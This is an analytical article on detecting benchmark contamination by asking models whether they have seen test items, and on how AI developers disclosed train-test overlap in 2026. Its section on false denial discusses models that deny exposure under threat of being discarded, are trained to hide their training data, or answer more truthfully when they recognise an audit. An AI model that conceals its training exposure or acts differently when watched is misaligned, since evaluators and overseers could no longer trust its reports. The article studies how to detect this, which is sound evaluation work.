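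With 200 questions in each audit group and 1,000 in the benchmark, sampling error gives the corrected share a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 39%. The larger uncertainty is whether the model's error rates are the same on the benchmark as in the audit. If the benchmark's well-known style raises the false-alarm rate to 20%, the corrected share falls to 12.5%. If the benchmark's questions appeared less often in the training data than the inserted ones, the hit rate might be 40%, and the corrected share would be 50%.

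Using several wordings can partly check this assumption. Suppose a more lenient wording has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 30% in the audit. If 30% of the benchmark was in the training data, the model should answer "seen" for 45% of it under that wording. If it answers "seen" for 60%, the corrected share is also 60%, which contradicts the first estimate of 30%, so the error rates for at least one wording don't carry over. Agreement between the wordings would be weaker evidence that the rates carry over, because both estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

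An outsider who knows only the false-alarm rate can calculate a minimum. The hit rate can't exceed 100%, so

$$\pi \ge \frac{q-f}{1-f} = \frac{0.15}{0.90} \approx 0.17$$

provided that the false-alarm rate carries over. The same figures set no useful maximum. If the model recognized only a quarter of what it had seen, the whole benchmark could have been in its training data.

Even if the corrected share is accurate, verdicts on single questions remain unreliable. In the example, 28% of the "seen" verdicts and 16% of the "not seen" verdicts are wrong. Someone who deleted every flagged question would lose 70 clean ones and keep 120 that the model had seen. Asking the model ten times about each question probably wouldn't help much, because a new question that seems familiar once is likely to seem familiar again.

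The reports can also give a rough estimate of how much exposure raised the score. In the example, the model has seen 72% of the flagged questions and 16% of the rest. If exposure adds 20 points to accuracy, the flagged questions should score about 11 points higher (0.56 × 20). But the model may also be more likely to flag easy questions, which would create a gap even if exposure had no effect. The auditor can check for this using the held-out questions. The model hasn't seen any of them, so exposure can't explain a gap between those it flags and the rest.

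### False denial and ignorance

When a model answers "not seen" about an inserted question, it may be unable to tell. Training may have left no lasting trace, or a trace that the model can't use in its report. The answer is a false denial only if the model could have reported the exposure.

If a model denies having seen a question but then completes it from the opening line, this recall test alone can't show whether the model could already recognize the question when it denied seeing it. The opening line may have brought out a memory the model couldn't reach before, just as a first letter can help people recall a word on the tip of their tongue.

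A better test changes the incentive and keeps the question the same. In a random half of the conversations, the auditor could tell the model that the developer will discard any version that reports contamination, and in the other half that its answer has no consequences. Suppose the hit rate is 60% without the threat and 20% with it. Ignorance can't explain that difference, but caution might, since a model that is unsure about a question may need stronger evidence before it says "seen" when the stakes are high. The auditor should therefore look at questions for which the model supplied details it could hardly have guessed when there was no threat. If the model, when threatened, denies having seen those questions, caution is a much less likely explanation.

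A model's written reasoning could also reveal a false denial, for example if the model identified the exact question before answering "not seen". The absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that the denial is true, because penalties in training can remove them.

Neither test would catch a model that denies exposure under every condition and never mentions it in its reasoning. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) warns that tests run from outside can fail if a developer fine-tunes its model not to reveal training data. A developer could measure how serious this weakness is by making two versions of a model, only one of which is trained on a set of questions and then trained to deny having seen them. Auditors would then try to identify which version had seen the questions.

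An auditor with access to the parameters can also fine-tune a copy of the model on truthful answers about some of the inserted and held-out questions. If the copy's reports about the remaining pairs quickly become accurate, it must be using a trace that was already in the model. This wouldn't prove that the original model was concealing anything, because the fine-tuning might have taught the copy to use the trace.

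No current check on a model can prove that it never trained on an item. Some exposures leave a trace too weak for any existing detector, and only the training data records can reveal them. An audit also cannot rule out that the model recognizes the audit and reports more truthfully there than elsewhere.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

Developers usually describe how they tested a new model in a system card or model card. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), has a short section on removing test items from the training data, which Anthropic calls "not an exact science". Anthropic warns that contamination may have inflated the model's score of 99.79% on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest. The training data included web pages up to May 2025, after the contest took place. Anthropic also disclosed that the model had trained on the public portion of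 ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. The model's score of 94% came from private puzzles, so the disclosure means it had practised the format but doesn't imply that it had seen the answers.

The card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, goes into much more detail. The table shows how Anthropic handled four cases.

| Benchmark | Check | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (three versions) | Compare the model's code with the reference solution | Lead over Opus 4.6 shrinks by at most 3.5 points | Report the scores |
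| CharXiv (questions about charts) | Search the training data; alter 100 items | Most question–answer pairs are in the data; scores are higher on the altered items | Report the score |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | Search the training data | A large fraction of the images are in the data | Omit the score |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Answer without web access or extended reasoning | 24.0% correct | Report the score with a warning |

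For SWE-bench, a Claude model compared every solution with the reference and estimated the probability that the solution came from memory. It looked for evidence such as identical code where other approaches would have worked, or the same distinctive comments. It was told to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program also checked for copied comments. Anthropic removed a problem from the comparison if either check flagged any attempt by any of the models. At its main threshold, this removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each version.

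Mythos Preview's full scores are 9.5 to 24.4 points higher than Opus 4.6's, so a 3.5-point reduction leaves most of the lead. Anthropic concludes that memorization doesn't explain the improvement, and says the model also improved on internal tests that were not in any training data. The conclusion is plausible, but the filter detects only copying that is visible in the code. It would miss a solution if the model remembered how a bug was fixed but wrote the fix in its own way. Anthropic doesn't report the filter's hit rate or false-alarm rate. It could measure both by running the filter on solutions from models known to have trained on the problems and from models known not to have.

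The CharXiv result is harder to interpret. Anthropic altered each question or image so that the correct answer changed, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals. This makes a large effect of memorization unlikely, but the altered items may simply have been easier. If they were 5 points easier and memorization added 3 points on the originals, a model would still score 2 points higher on the altered items.

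Mythos Preview scored 86.9% on BrowseComp with web access and 24.0% without it. Some of its correct answers without web access came after long deductions. Among short responses, 15.1% were correct, and Anthropic considers this a better upper limit on memorization than 24.0%. It isn't a strict limit, because a model might recall an answer only after a search or some reasoning has brought up a related fact.

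None of these checks involves asking the model whether it has seen the questions. Anthropic could easily add that question and compare the answers with its search results for CharXiv and MMMU-Pro.

By September 2026, Anthropic had moved towards newer tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no separate section on contamination and no results for SWE-bench Verified, CharXiv or BrowseComp. It does include DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that its creators wrote from scratch to avoid contamination. It also warns about ArXivMath, a test with questions based on the findings of recent mathematics papers. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without tools on the June 2026 questions, but its training data extended into that month, and Anthropic had not checked whether the data overlapped with the questions.

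OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified after auditing the benchmark. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, it also created an internal test called ExploitBench (June–August 2026) to answer the objection that models had seen older security flaws in training. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification about which of its alignment tests it had constructed after training. For the European Union, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) discloses types and quantities of training data, but these totals can't show whether a particular benchmark question was in the data.

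Google's disclosures are less specific. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) refers readers to a separate page for its testing methods. Kili Technology, a data company, notes that Google's report on its open model Gemma 4 mentions removing benchmark items from the training data but doesn't explain how. Kili also says contamination can't explain the model's gain on the 2026 AIME contest, because the pre-training data ended in January 2025. However, post-training data can be more recent.

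The clearest accidental leak of 2026 involved CursorBench, a private test run by Cursor, which makes a code editor. Epoch AI describes the test as an internal set of tasks from real Cursor sessions. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, and disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's own code. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, but "the exact impact is unclear". Cursor left the score out of the announcement, removed the code from the data for future models and began a larger revision of the test. According to handyai's *Model Drop*, SpaceXAI published no model card for Grok 4.5.

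The footnote describes a leak of Cursor's code, not of the test questions. If some tasks involve changes to that code, the snapshot may have contained finished solutions or only made the model familiar with the files. Grok 4.5 could therefore have truthfully answered "no" when asked whether it had seen a particular task, even though the training data had helped it.

### The proposal to report train-test overlap

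Zhang and colleagues argue that whenever a developer publishes a score on a public test, it should also publish either its training data or the train-test overlap, meaning how much of the test appears in that data. They compare this to the convention of reporting a confidence interval with a statistical result. Developers could choose how to measure overlap but would have to describe their method.

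The researchers examined the leading models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. Nine models met their standard. Four of these had public training data, and the developers of the other five had published overlap figures or described how they filtered the data. Three more developers supplied information after the researchers contacted them, bringing the total to 12 of 30. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed because Anthropic had published no analysis, and Gemini 1.5 Pro failed because Google had given too little detail about its method.

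Anthropic's 2026 disclosures are a clear improvement, but they still don't give a number for every test. The Mythos Preview card describes the overlap as "the majority" of CharXiv's question–answer pairs and "a large fraction" of MMMU-Pro's images.

A published number can also be misleading. GPT-4 is one of the nine models that met the standard, yet Zhang and colleagues use it as an example of an unreliable claim. OpenAI had reported no contamination for a set of Codeforces programming problems. Outsiders then found that GPT-4 solved all ten pre-2021 problems they tried and none of the more recent ones. The two groups of problems may have differed in difficulty, but a contrast this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

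Zhang and colleagues chose not to judge the quality of each developer's method. That quality matters because a search for shared runs of words can miss reworded copies. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that such copies and other similar examples explain part of the recent rise in scores on reasoning benchmarks, because larger training sets contain more of them. A useful disclosure would therefore state the matching rule and estimate the share of known reworded copies it finds.

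### Alternatives to asking the model

Searching the training data is the most direct way to find exposure, and it doesn't depend on what the model recalls or reports. Outsiders can't search the data for most commercial models, and even a perfect search doesn't measure how exposure affects scores. Anthropic found most of the CharXiv questions in the training data, but it needed the altered items to test whether exposure had raised scores.

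Private tests reduce the chance of exposure, but outsiders must trust the owner that the questions are sound. The questions can also leak when someone runs the test, since the model's developer may store the prompts and train on them later. To prevent this, Google DeepMind (2026) describes running the test in a protected computing environment where the evaluator can't see the model's parameters and Google can't see the questions. This keeps the questions from leaking during the run, but it doesn't help if they or their source material have already reached the training data another way, as Cursor's code did.

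Newly written tests are harder to contaminate, and anyone can inspect them after publication. But each new model may have trained on the previous year's questions, as the ArXivMath case illustrates, so someone has to keep paying for new ones. Replacing the questions also makes models from different years hard to compare, because the new set may be easier or harder than the old one. Even a new question can closely resemble an older one in the training data.

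A model's own reports take less work to collect than any of these and can be used with old public benchmarks, but their error rates are usually unknown. They may be most useful for deciding which questions to search for. They add little to a search for exact copies, because a computer can easily check every question. Finding reworded copies takes much more work, because a person or another model has to compare each question with many candidates. In the example with 1,000 questions, a developer that could check only 250 would find 180 exposed questions among those the model flagged, compared with about 75 in a random selection, assuming that the search found every copy. The developer should still check a random sample of the others, because the model had also seen 120 of the 750 questions it didn't flag.
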